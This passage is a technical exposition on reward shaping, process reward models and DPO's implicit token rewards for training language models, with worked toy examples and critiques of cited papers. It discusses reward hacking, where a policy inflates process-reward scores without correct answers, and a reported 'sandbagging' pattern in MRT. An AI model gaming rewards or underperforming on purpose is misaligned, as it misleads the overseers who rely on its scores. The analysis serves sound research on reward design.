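*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only the scores of a process reward model and no outcome reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the paper attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves few AIME problems even without this training, so the low accuracy does not prove that training made it worse, but the result does show that nearly all of the rise in reward came from something other than correct answers.

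The two reward models that Tiwari and colleagues studied led to different behaviour. The first estimates the chance of success, and they used its score at the last step as the total. The policy trained on it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. The second looks for errors, and they used its minimum step score as the total. The policy trained on it wrote very little text, which contained few errors because it had little substance.

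### Clipped and verified scores

Clipping can make an otherwise harmless step reward change the optimal policy. If the code clips negative step rewards to zero, the response receives the shaping reward of 0.631 for A, but the code never deducts it at the next token. This is the same mistake that earlier raised the probability of AC from 0.500 to 0.600. Symmetric limits do not solve the problem. Suppose a potential rises by 0.9 in one step and falls by 0.3 in each of the next three. With limits of ±0.5, the response gains 0.5 and then loses 0.9, for a net loss of 0.4, whereas the unclipped rewards sum to zero.

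Clipping each response's total step reward is safer because it directly limits max δ − min δ. To keep every relative probability within a factor of 2 at β = 0.05, the totals for responses to the same prompt must lie within 0.035 of each other.

Scores from a proof checker are much harder to fool, but their sum can still depend on proof length. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, every tactic (a single proof step) in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive one fixed score and later tactics receive another. If these scores were summed as rewards, a valid proof with 20 tactics would receive 10 more than one with 10 tactics.

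The method avoids the sum by using each score to update only the first token of its own tactic. The paper reports that passing later scores back to earlier tactics made training unstable. With the per-tactic scores and a KL term in the objective, one 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark with 64 attempts per problem. Its result on ProofNet stayed at 19%.

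### A bonus for the quality of reasoning

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* adds a learned thinking score to the reward for a correct answer. The reward is

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · sigmoid(r_t)),

where r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the thinking score, and α is 0.2. The sigmoid squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Correct answers therefore earn between 0.8 and 1, and wrong answers earn 0. A theorem in the paper claims that this reward keeps the same set of optimal policies as r_v alone.

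The proof treats the thinking score as a potential, Φ(s) = 1(r_v = 1) · TRM(s), where TRM(s) is the score of the text so far and the first factor is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This function does not meet the theorem's conditions.

A potential is a function of the state, so each state can have only one. The formula's potential also depends on what the model writes next. In the four-response tree, the state after A leads to a correct answer if the model writes C and to a wrong one if it writes D, so the formula would have to give that state two potentials, TRM(A) and 0.

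The potential is also not zero at the end of the response, so the potential differences add up to the score of the finished response, which is the bonus itself. The proof subtracts αTRM(s) from the optimal Q-values and shows that the result satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped reward. This requires the value after the last token to be −αTRM of the finished response, but in training that value is zero.

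Two correct responses are enough for a counterexample. Suppose BC and AC are both correct, with sigmoid scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Under r_v alone, both earn 1, and every mixture of the two is hard-optimal. With the bonus, BC earns 0.98 and AC 0.82, so only the policy that always writes BC is optimal. If the reference model writes them equally often, the soft-optimal policy at β = 0.05 makes BC 24.5 times as likely as AC with the bonus and equally likely without it.

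The rewards of two correct responses can differ by at most 0.2, which changes their relative probability by a factor of up to 55 at β = 0.05. Correct responses also lose probability to wrong ones, because the bonus lowers their reward from 1. In the original tree, with AC as the only correct response and a sigmoid score of 0.5, AC earns 0.9 and its probability at the example's β falls from 0.500 to 0.473.

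A policy that maximizes the new reward exactly still writes only correct responses if it can, because a correct response always earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0. This is weaker than leaving the optimal policy unchanged, since the reward also favors some correct responses over others, as its designers intend. According to a second theorem in the paper, the bonus distinguishes efficient correct solutions from redundant ones, and a reward that does this cannot leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

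Three models trained with GRPO and the bonus scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher on average than models trained on correctness alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored 46.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with the bonus and 44.0% without it. The objective includes a KL term, so the reweighting factor applies to its optimum.

### SHAPE's length-dependent discount

*SHAPE* also starts from potential-based shaping, but it changes the optimal policy on purpose to make responses shorter. It divides a response into segments, 8 for the smaller models, and estimates the potential at each boundary as the share of short continuations that reach the correct answer. Segment k has the score

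R + α(γ_k Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)),

where R is the outcome reward and α = 0.3. The factor γ_k falls linearly from 1 to 0.9 as the segment grows to a reference length, and stays at 0.9 for longer segments.

Adding up the shaping terms over the response gives

α[Φ(end) − Φ(prompt) − Σ_k (1 − γ_k)Φ(s_{k+1})].

The sum over segments penalizes length. With a potential of 0.5 at every boundary, the penalty is 0.12 for eight segments at the reference length and 0.06 for eight segments at half that length. At β = 0.05, this difference would multiply the probability of the shorter response relative to the longer one by 3.3. SHAPE sets the KL and entropy coefficients to zero, so its optimal policy chooses the response with the smaller penalty when two correct responses are otherwise equal.

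The appendix proves that the reward strictly decreases as a segment gets longer, but the proof omits the floor of 0.9. Once a segment reaches the reference length, additional tokens no longer lower the reward.

The penalty is proportional to the potential, so it also depends on when the response becomes easy to finish. If all eight segments are at the reference length, a response with a potential of 1 from the first boundary on loses 0.24, while one whose potential stays at 0 until the last boundary loses 0.03. This slightly favours responses that delay their progress.

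SHAPE was designed to remove a larger incentive of this kind from an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT). MRT scores a segment as R + α(R − Φ(s_k)). The paper states that the intermediate potentials cancel in MRT's total, but in this formula each one remains with a minus sign. The same delay would then be worth 0.3 · 7 = 2.1, ten times as much as under SHAPE.

In the experiments, the share of segments with a falling potential was volatile under MRT, with late spikes, and declined steadily under SHAPE. The paper interprets the spikes as "sandbagging", meaning the model gets into difficulty on purpose to collect a bonus for recovering. That explanation depends on the scores acting as rewards for the whole response. If MRT uses each score only to update the tokens of its own segment, Φ(s_k) is a baseline that the segment cannot influence, and subtracting it does not change the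 expected update. A comparison on one 1.5-billion-parameter model cannot show which explanation is right.

SHAPE claims "task consistency" rather than policy invariance, meaning that every correct response has a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. With α = 0.3, the proof gives at least 0.7 for correct responses and at most 0.3 for wrong ones. This guarantee compares finished responses, but which responses are correct isn't known in advance during training, so training may favor a policy with a lower chance of success if its penalty is smaller. Consistent with this, lowering the floor from 0.9 to 0.7 in the ablation cut the average response on AIME 2024 from 6,164 tokens to 4,580, and performance collapsed because the model stopped reasoning too early. The proof holds for any floor, so it does not rule out this collapse.

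The paper instead attributes the collapse to negative rewards for good steps. A floor below 0.875 can give a negative shaping reward to a step that raises the potential from 7/8 to 1, and the paper concludes that a floor of 0.7 makes collapse mathematically inevitable. But a negative reward for a good step is not harmful in itself, because the effect on the policy depends on the total shaping reward over the response. With a constant discount factor that also applies to the return, potential-based shaping often produces such rewards and still preserves the optimal policy.

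With the floor at 0.9, SHAPE moved the policy in the direction its designers intended, improving accuracy by about 3 percentage points over GRPO on three models and using about 30% fewer tokens.

### Reducing the weight during training

A step reward that changes the optimum can still be worth using if the model would otherwise rarely receive a reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested rewards written by a language model on small grid worlds, using PPO with an entropy coefficient of 0.1 and no KL penalty to a reference model. In a task where the agent has to find a key and open a door, it succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without step rewards and 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward function in response to diagnostics.

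In another task, the agent only has to cross a gap in a lava field. Success fell from 64.4% without step rewards to 38.2% with the language model's first attempt at writing them. The spread between runs was about 20 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain even with 10 runs per condition. One of the two most common faults in the generated rewards was "reward flooding", where step rewards accumulate until they outweigh the reward for finishing.

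The balance can also shift within a single run. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with GRPO on a weighted combination of an outcome reward and a process reward. With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined after the 30th update. The agent scored lower than an agent trained only on the outcome reward on all but one type of task. The paper suggests that the agent overused behaviours the process reward encourages, such as inspecting images and reflecting, and so ran out of its allotted interactions.

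Lowering the process reward's weight λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. The reweighting factor, exp(λδ(y)/β), returns to 1 for every response as λ reaches zero. With a KL penalty to a fixed reference model, the optimum depends only on the current reward, so the original optimum is restored. Without a penalty, the policy can keep whichever of several equally good responses the process reward favoured earlier. Early step rewards can also have a lasting effect because training stops before it reaches any optimum. The agent with the decaying weight reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than the agent with the fixed weight, even though it no longer received a process reward for doing so.

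## Reading token-level rewards off a preference-trained model

Besides probes, proof checkers and separately trained reward models, a language model π_θ that has already learned from human preferences can provide a reward for every token. The token's implicit reward is β log(π_θ/π_ref). If preference training reached its optimum, the implicit reward of a text is in the same equivalence class as the reward behind the preferences.

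### Learning a policy from preferences

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. The usual statistical model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that an annotator picks response y over y′ with probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the four-response tree, AC has a reward of 1 and the others 0, so annotators pick AC over AD in 73.1% of comparisons and choose between two wrong responses at random.

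Ordinary RLHF fits a reward model to these labels and then trains the policy against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, needs only one training stage. It starts from the closed form p*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z and solves it for the reward:

R(y) = β log(p*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Because Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses. DPO therefore replaces R in the Bradley–Terry model with the log ratio of the model it is training, and minimizes the average of

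−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues print the closed form without the division by β, and Z where β log Z should stand, but neither slip affects the loss.

With enough comparisons in the tree, the loss is lowest when the log ratio of AC exceeds that of every other response by 1. AC is then three times as likely as each of them, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. DPO thus reaches the soft optimum without sampling responses from the model during training.

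### The implicit reward of a token

DPO treats each response as a single choice, and its log ratio is a score for the whole text. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, the score is also a sum with one term per token. For the optimal policy, each term is the token's soft advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). For text with γ = 1, Q*(s, a) is r(s, a) + V*(s′), where s′ is the state after the token, which gives the identity that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

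β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a potential difference, with the soft value as the potential. A complete response has a soft value of zero, as the shaping theorem requires. Rafailov and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem to conclude that the optimal policy is the same under both rewards. That theorem covers only the optimum without regularization, but the KL version proved earlier supports their conclusion.

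The table works out the identity for the tree.

| Token | π* | π_ref | r | + V*(next state) | − V*(state) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0.262 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.369 | −0.369 |
| C after A | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.631 | 0.369 |
| D after A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.631 | −0.631 |
| C or D after B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards of AC's two tokens sum to 0.631, which is its true reward of 1 minus the prompt's soft value of 0.369. Those of each wrong response sum to −0.369, so AC is still ahead by exactly 1. The model now assigns credit from the first token, even though every label was for a complete response.

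Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in a tree of texts. Any language model, however it was trained, is therefore soft-optimal for some reward. The logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, can serve as the Q-values of that reward. If every logit after A rises by the same amount, the token probabilities stay the same, but the corresponding reward moves from A to the token after it. The log ratio does not change under such shifts. Of all the rewards for which a policy is soft-optimal, it always gives the one whose soft value is zero in every state.

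Restricting rewards to this form does not reduce DPO's ability to fit preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any token-level reward, some log ratio gives the same preference probabilities between complete responses. But the labels are not enough to identify the original reward.

### What the log ratio loses

Subtracting V*(prompt) removes any constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt, so comparing implicit rewards across prompts gives little information about which prompt received the better answer.

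A response has an implicit reward of zero when its true reward equals the soft value of the prompt. Unless the reference model's responses all earn the same reward, the soft value is higher than their average reward, so a response with average reward has a negative implicit reward. In the tree, the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses is −0.119, which is −β times the KL divergence of π_ref from π*.

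Developers noticed a version of this effect before they could explain it. The probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained the larger of the two Pythia models mentioned earlier to summarize Reddit posts. When they first fine-tuned it on example summaries and used the result as the reference, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined, while the gap between them widened. The usual method fine-tunes the reference on the preferred responses alone, so those responses resemble samples from the reference and their average log ratio has to become negative. Without fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

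The original division of reward among the tokens is also lost. *RED* (Li, Li et al., 2024) divides the same kind of total differently. It scores the text so far with an ordinary reward model after each token and uses the change in score as that token's reward. The changes add up to the full response's score minus the bare prompt's score, so the total differs from the outcome reward only by a constant that depends only on the prompt.

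If the reward model scored each partial text in the tree by the chance that a random continuation of it is correct, RED would assign 0.25 to A and 0.5 to C after A. The implicit rewards for the same steps are 0.262 and 0.369. Both sets of rewards give the same soft-optimal policy. Each of Li and colleagues' rewards depends on the previous text as well as the current one, which is why they call the rewards non-Markovian. But the state contains all earlier text, so the rewards fit an ordinary Markov decision process.

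### What the identity assumes

The identity describes the optimal policy π*, but a developer has a trained network π_θ. If annotators always picked the correct response, no finite reward gap would fit their choices. This happens with correctness labels on mathematics problems, where a right answer always beats a wrong one. The DPO loss would keep falling as the probability of AC approached 1, and the implicit reward of D after A would fall without limit, so the size of the implicit rewards would depend on when training stopped.

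The data must also cover the choices whose rewards we want to read. Suppose the pairs compare AC only with AD. The loss fixes the probability of C after A at 3/4 but does not depend on the probability of A. A model that leaves the probability of A at 1/2 fits the data perfectly and gives A an implicit reward of 0. With the full set of comparisons, that reward would have been 0.262.

Both responses in a pair must start from the same prompt, because otherwise the soft values of the two prompts don't cancel in the difference. The responses must also be complete. Comparing the fragments A and B would give a gap of 0.262 + 0.369 = 0.631, even though neither token has earned any reward yet. That gap is the difference between the soft values after A and after B, whereas the labels in the loss refer to the rewards of complete responses.

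### Tools with random outputs

Rafailov and colleagues suggest DPO for agents that browse the web before answering, with training on complete episodes. In such episodes the next state depends partly on chance, and the soft value of the next state in the identity becomes an average over the possible outcomes:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] − V*(s).

The added terms are still a potential difference averaged over next states, which leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. But the terms no longer cancel along an episode. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, give the sum over a whole episode:

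Σ β log(π*/π_ref) = Σ r − V*(prompt) + Σ (E[V*(s′)] − V*(s′)).

In the last sum, the first term is the average soft value over possible next states, and the second is the soft value of the actual next state. Zhong and colleagues set this sum to zero because transitions are deterministic when a model generates text without tools.

We can see its size by changing the tree so that writing A calls a tool that returns x or y with probability 1/2 each. After x, C has reward 1 and D has reward 0. After y, both have reward 0. The soft values are 0.631 after x and 0 after y, so the soft value of A is their average, 0.315, and that of the prompt is 0.171.

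| Episode | Total reward | Sum of implicit rewards | Sum plus V*(prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, x, C | 1 | 0.513 | 0.685 |
| A, x, D | 0 | −0.487 | −0.315 |
| A, y, C or D | 0 | 0.144 | 0.315 |
| B, C or D | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |

If the tool's output were not random, the last column would equal the total reward. Here it is too low by 0.315 when the tool returns x and too high by 0.315 when it returns y. The log ratio covers only the model's own choices, so it can't reflect whether the tool's output was lucky.

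That property is sensible in a reward for the model, but it creates a problem for learning from preferences. Annotators who judge episodes by total reward would reward the luck too, and no policy has log ratios that match their choices. The policy that best fits such comparisons is therefore not the soft optimum. The invariance result still holds if we know π*, but we can't expect DPO on these episodes to find it.

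### Implicit process reward models

In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) use the log ratio to score reasoning steps without labelling them. They train a model to score complete solutions and define the score as r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)). The score of a step is then β times the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so any loss that trains outcome scores also yields a process reward model. DPO is one such loss. Cross-entropy is another, and it does not need preference pairs because it treats σ(r_θ(y)) as the predicted probability that a solution is correct.

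Their central result concerns the running total q of the log ratios up to some point in the response. It satisfies

q = β log E_ref[exp(r_θ(y)/β)],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model could complete the text. The proof needs only that the probabilities of π_θ add up to 1, so it holds for any trained model, optimal or not.

The quantity q is an exponential average of the outcome reward over completions and, like the soft value, lies between the mean and the maximum, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation, "i.e., the Q value". In the tree, the state after A has a mean reward of 0.5, an exponential average of 0.631 and a maximum of 1. Yuan and colleagues normalize the rewards, which lowers all three numbers by V*(prompt) = 0.369, so q after A is 0.262, the implicit reward in the table above.

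The bounds matter because automatic labelling methods estimate one or the other. Math-Shepherd samples several completions of a partial solution and can label the last step by the share that succeed (the mean) or by whether any succeeds (the maximum). Yuan and colleagues argue that the mean underrates a step when the sampling model is too weak to finish the problem, that the maximum overrates it, and that a value in between may be more accurate.

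Each of the three estimates is correct for a different policy. The reference model succeeds half the time after A, while a model that never errs always succeeds. The best a KL-regularized policy can achieve after subtracting its penalty is 0.631. For that reason, and not because it lies between the other two, 0.631 is the right number for shaping a run with the same β and reference model. At the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues chose, it would rise to 0.965. A state from which the reference model succeeds only 1% of the time would still have a soft value of 0.770 at that β, so a model with this β separates promising from unpromising steps much less sharply than a success rate does.

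Yuan and colleagues choose among responses by comparing their lowest step rewards. This departs from the theory, because the preference data determines only each response's total reward. The table gives the lowest token reward in each response for three reward functions from the same equivalence class.

| Reward | AC | AD | BC and BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for the token that makes a correct answer unreachable | 0 | −1 | −1 |
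| Implicit reward | 0.262 | −0.631 | −0.369 |

The outcome reward gives no ranking, and the implicit reward puts AD below BC although both are equally wrong. A potential of 2 for the state after A would give C after A a reward of −1 and rank AC below BC. Selecting by the lowest step can work well in practice, but the reason must be how the implicit reward happens to assign credit to steps.

### A constraint on the implicit reward

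The formula for q has a further consequence, which is an inference from it and not a result that Yuan and colleagues report. Before the first token, the running total is 0. Setting q = 0 gives, for every prompt,

E_ref[exp(r_θ(y)/β)] = 1.

Since exp(r_θ/β) equals π_θ/π_ref, its average under π_ref is the sum of the probabilities of π_θ, which is 1. Raising the implicit rewards of some responses to a prompt therefore requires lowering those of others.

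The constraint is harmless for a pairwise loss such as DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and subtracting a constant from all of that prompt's rewards can always satisfy the constraint. Cross-entropy training depends on the absolute level of each reward, so the constraint can prevent it from fitting the labels.

Suppose a grader accepts AC 73.1% of the time and each of the other three responses 50% of the time, with training samples drawn from the reference model. Rewards of 1 for AC and 0 for the rest match these rates, but their exponential terms average 1.5 instead of the required 1, so no model can have them as implicit rewards. The best fit that satisfies this constraint gives 0.459 to AC and −0.224 to the rest. This shrinks the gap between AC and the others from 1 to 0.683, and the trained model writes AC with probability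 0.414 instead of 0.500. Adding a learned constant for each prompt to r_θ inside the loss would remove the distortion. In this example, the correct constant is V*(prompt) = 0.369.

The constraint has a stronger effect when β is small and labels are only right or wrong. If the reference model solves a problem with probability p, the average implicit reward of its correct solutions cannot exceed β log(1/p). For p = 1/2 and β = 0.05, this limit is 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted probability of correctness of only 51%. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing up the reward of every correct solution, even when the model already ranks all of them above all wrong ones.

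The limit applies to the average over everything the reference model might write, but a training set contains only a few solutions per problem. A single long solution can have a large implicit reward because the reference model writes that exact text so rarely. The model can therefore lower the loss further by raising the probability of the sampled solutions at the expense of unseen ones. This effect is strongest for problems where the sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong, because the loss then pushes their probabilities in the same direction and only the probability of unseen text can change to compensate.

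### Edited summaries and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues tested the token-level reading with their summarization model. The writer of one Reddit post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position in a correct summary, then computed the implicit reward of every token. The rewards were low on both errors and about the same as before on the other tokens. Two further edits, which inserted a busted knee and an iPhone into summaries of other posts, gave the same pattern.

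This matches the soft value's behavior in the tree, where B receives −0.369 for ruling out the correct answer and the next token receives 0. The reference model would also give a salary of 250,000 low probability in that context, but dividing by π_ref removes that effect, so the low reward comes from what DPO added. However, the evidence is qualitative, consisting of a few examples with a conspicuous factual error, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

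Their other experiment used beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. A search that maximizes reward plus β log π_ref over the next few tokens, plus the soft value of the state it reaches, ranks texts by their probability under π*. At the first token of the tree, for example, the search objective is −0.631 + 0.631 = 0 for A and −0.631 for B, and each number equals V*(prompt) plus β log π* for that token. Beam search therefore needs no separate value function if the policy is optimal.

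Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries for 256 held-out posts with DPO models trained at three values of β, and GPT-4 compared them with the preferred human-labelled summaries. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long, which they interpret as overoptimization of a learned reward. The improvement is comparable to published gains from searches with a trained value function. It supports the equivalence only indirectly, because favouring more probable text might also improve a model whose log ratios cannot be read as token-level rewards.

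The same reading applies to proxy tuning, in which a developer steers a large model by multiplying its token probabilities by the ratio π_θ/π_ref of a small trained model and its reference. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this ratio as an advantage that guides decoding. The guidance is approximate because the soft values in the ratio come from the small reference model. If the large model chooses A half the time but writes C after A only a quarter of the time, its KL-regularized optimum gives AC a probability of 0.300, while multiplying token by token gives 0.333. The ratio for A is too high for the large model because the small reference model follows A with C half the time.

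### Choosing the best of 64 solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit process reward models on about 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the reference model. For 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, three other models or copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each wrote up to 64 solutions, and the reward model chose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The average covers all three generators and choices among 4, 16 and 64 solutions. The last column gives the scoring model's own accuracy on the problems.

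| Scorer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one solution | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | | |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Implicit reward, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Math-Shepherd method, same data | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 | |
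| Probability under the reference model | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

The implicit reward from DPO did better on average than the model trained on Math-Shepherd labels, which needed about 38.8 times as much computation for data and training as the cross-entropy version. Yuan and colleagues write that all their variants beat the baselines, but the version trained with KTO, a loss for unpaired labels, was about 2 points worse than Math-Shepherd. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so most gaps between neighbouring rows are too small to rank the methods reliably. Adding step labels when training the DPO version did not consistently improve it.

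The cross-entropy variant improved from 48.4 to 49.0 when Yuan and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions within each problem. Balancing removes problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong, so the improvement is consistent with the constraint on the implicit reward. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the general advantage of balanced classes, and the difference is too small to tell which explanation is correct.

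The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that DPO learns the optimal policy. The model with the best rewards solved only 25.8% of the problems, down from 45.2% for the reference model. By the identity, its probabilities are the reference model's reweighted by exp(r_θ/β), so if the reweighting lowers accuracy, the implicit reward must be too high for some wrong solutions. At β = 0.05, a few such solutions can dominate the model's output. They may never appear when the rewards are used to choose among 64 solutions from another generator.

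Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model's skill as a reward model does not carry over to its skill as a policy. The result also means that choosing well among sampled solutions is weak evidence that the implicit rewards are correct everywhere, as a policy trained on them would need. Ranking solutions by the DPO model's probabilities alone, without the reference model, barely changed the accuracy. In theory this adds β log π_ref to the reward, but the reference model's likelihood was already a useful score for these problems.

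### Rewards on unimportant tokens

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, argue that the implicit reward often goes to the wrong tokens. In their example from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, a DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, and largely ignored the dollar amounts that made one right and the other wrong. They attribute this partly to using one network both to generate text and to assign rewards, since an imperfect policy can be confident in a bad token. They also attribute it to the division by π_ref, which can produce outliers.

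In an exactly optimal model, a token gets a positive implicit reward only if it earns reward or improves the response's prospects. A line break with no bearing on the answer would get zero, so large rewards on line breaks suggest imperfect training or a pattern in the data. The training solutions came from nine models of very different ability, so a format common among the stronger ones could predict correctness without contributing to it.

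Part of the effect may come from the plotting, because Chen and colleagues first standardized the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1. Implicit rewards tend to be negative on average, so a line break with a raw reward near zero can appear to have a high reward.

Their alternative, Q-RM, is a separate network that scores each token given the text so far. It models preferences with the average token reward instead of the sum. The soft value of the prompt cancels when subtracting the sums for two responses, but not when subtracting their averages if the responses differ in length. Chen and colleagues replace the leftover term with a fixed number, 2 in their experiments. They also assume that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic, which lets them avoid summing over the vocabulary.

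They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each kind of reward. With PPO, the average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was 52.6% with Q-RM, 48.0% with implicit rewards from DPO, 47.0% with the cross-entropy version and 46.7% with an outcome reward model. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the DPO rewards gave 47.6% and the outcome reward 48.6%, so token-level detail from DPO did not reliably help. The DPO reward model and the outcome model both predicted which of two responses was preferred more accurately than Q-RM did, but training on their rewards produced worse policies. All runs standardized the rewards, and the PPO runs used a discount factor of 0.9. Standardization and discounting can each change the optimal policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward quality.

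Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) reply in *Se-DPO* that the misplaced rewards reflect an early stage of training. They tracked the implicit rewards through a DPO run and found that the tokens with the largest rewards early on overlapped little with those at the end, and that the ranking gradually approached its final order. Agreement with the final ranking had to rise by the end, since the last checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself. A ranking can also settle on the wrong tokens, so stability alone does not answer Chen and colleagues.

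Another of their measurements supports part of the criticism. The implicit reward fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). Se-DPO therefore weights each token in the DPO loss, and a small network computes the weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty.

When the weights are unequal, the soft values no longer cancel along a response, and the total depends on how the reward is divided among tokens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They call their loss an approximation, don't claim it is invariant to shaping, and use the log ratio as a conventional way to divide the reward that anyone with the same two models can reproduce. The log ratio is a consistent choice, but the preference data gives no reason to prefer it to the division in RED.

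With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Se-DPO raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% for DPO to 50.6%, and on Arena-Hard from 36.2% to 43.3%. On MT-Bench it scored 6.9, below both DPO (8.2) and the model before preference training (7.9). With weights fixed in advance, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 41.2%, only slightly above DPO's. Updating the weights during training therefore seems to help on some benchmarks, but these scores do not measure whether the largest rewards fall on the tokens that decide an answer.

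## Training a model on the recovered rewards

A developer can also train a model on implicit rewards. In the simplest version, each token receives a reward of β₁ log(π_DPO/π_ref), where π_DPO is the preference-trained model, and the objective subtracts a KL penalty of weight β₂ for moving away from π_ref. The optimum depends on the ratio β₁/β₂. When β₁ = β₂, the optimum is π_DPO, the same model that supplied the rewards.

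### The optimum for a given pair of weights

With γ = 1, the token rewards of a response add up to β₁ log(π_DPO(y)/π_ref(y)). Putting this total into the closed form for complete responses gives

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · (π_DPO(y)/π_ref(y))^(β₁/β₂).

If the weights are equal, the exponent is 1, π_ref cancels, and π_DPO remains. The objective leads to the same conclusion. With β₁ = β₂ = β, a policy π scores the average of

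β log(π_DPO(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

over its own responses, which is −β KL(π‖π_DPO). This is zero for π_DPO and negative for every other policy.

The argument holds even if π_DPO is a poor model. The DPO reward model of Yuan and colleagues solved fewer problems than its reference model, so training the reference model to the optimum on those rewards at equal weights would make it worse.

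Any other ratio changes the effective β. If π_DPO is soft-optimal for a reward R at some β, its log ratio is R/β minus a constant, and the exponent multiplies this by β₁/β₂. The new run therefore has the same optimum as a run on R with a KL weight of β · β₂/β₁. The table gives the optimum in the four-response tree.

| β₁/β₂ | AC | Each wrong response | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.211 | 1.820 |
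| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.910 |
| 1.25 | 0.568 | 0.144 | 0.728 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.182 |

A ratio of 2 raises the probability of AC from 0.500 to 0.750, exactly as halving β would in a run on the outcome reward.

### Counting the outcome reward twice

Some recipes keep the outcome reward and add implicit rewards to give feedback earlier. If a model learned the implicit rewards from that same outcome reward, they add up to R(y) − V*(prompt), and the total becomes 2R(y) minus a constant. In the tree, the total reward is then 1 + 0.631 = 1.631 for AC and −0.369 for each wrong response. The gap grows from 1 to 2, and the probability of AC is again 0.750.

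The implicit reward can replace the outcome reward without changing the optimal policy, but adding it to the outcome reward does change that policy, because the implicit reward's total differs between responses to the same prompt.

The developer can keep the original optimum by giving the implicit reward a weight w and the outcome reward a weight 1 − w, so that the gap between AC and the others stays at 1. Subtracting the response's total implicit reward at the last token also works, because it turns the implicit rewards into pure shaping. Without a KL penalty, neither correction is needed if the implicit reward is exact, because doubling a reward does not change which responses score highest.

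### Using the reward with another reference model

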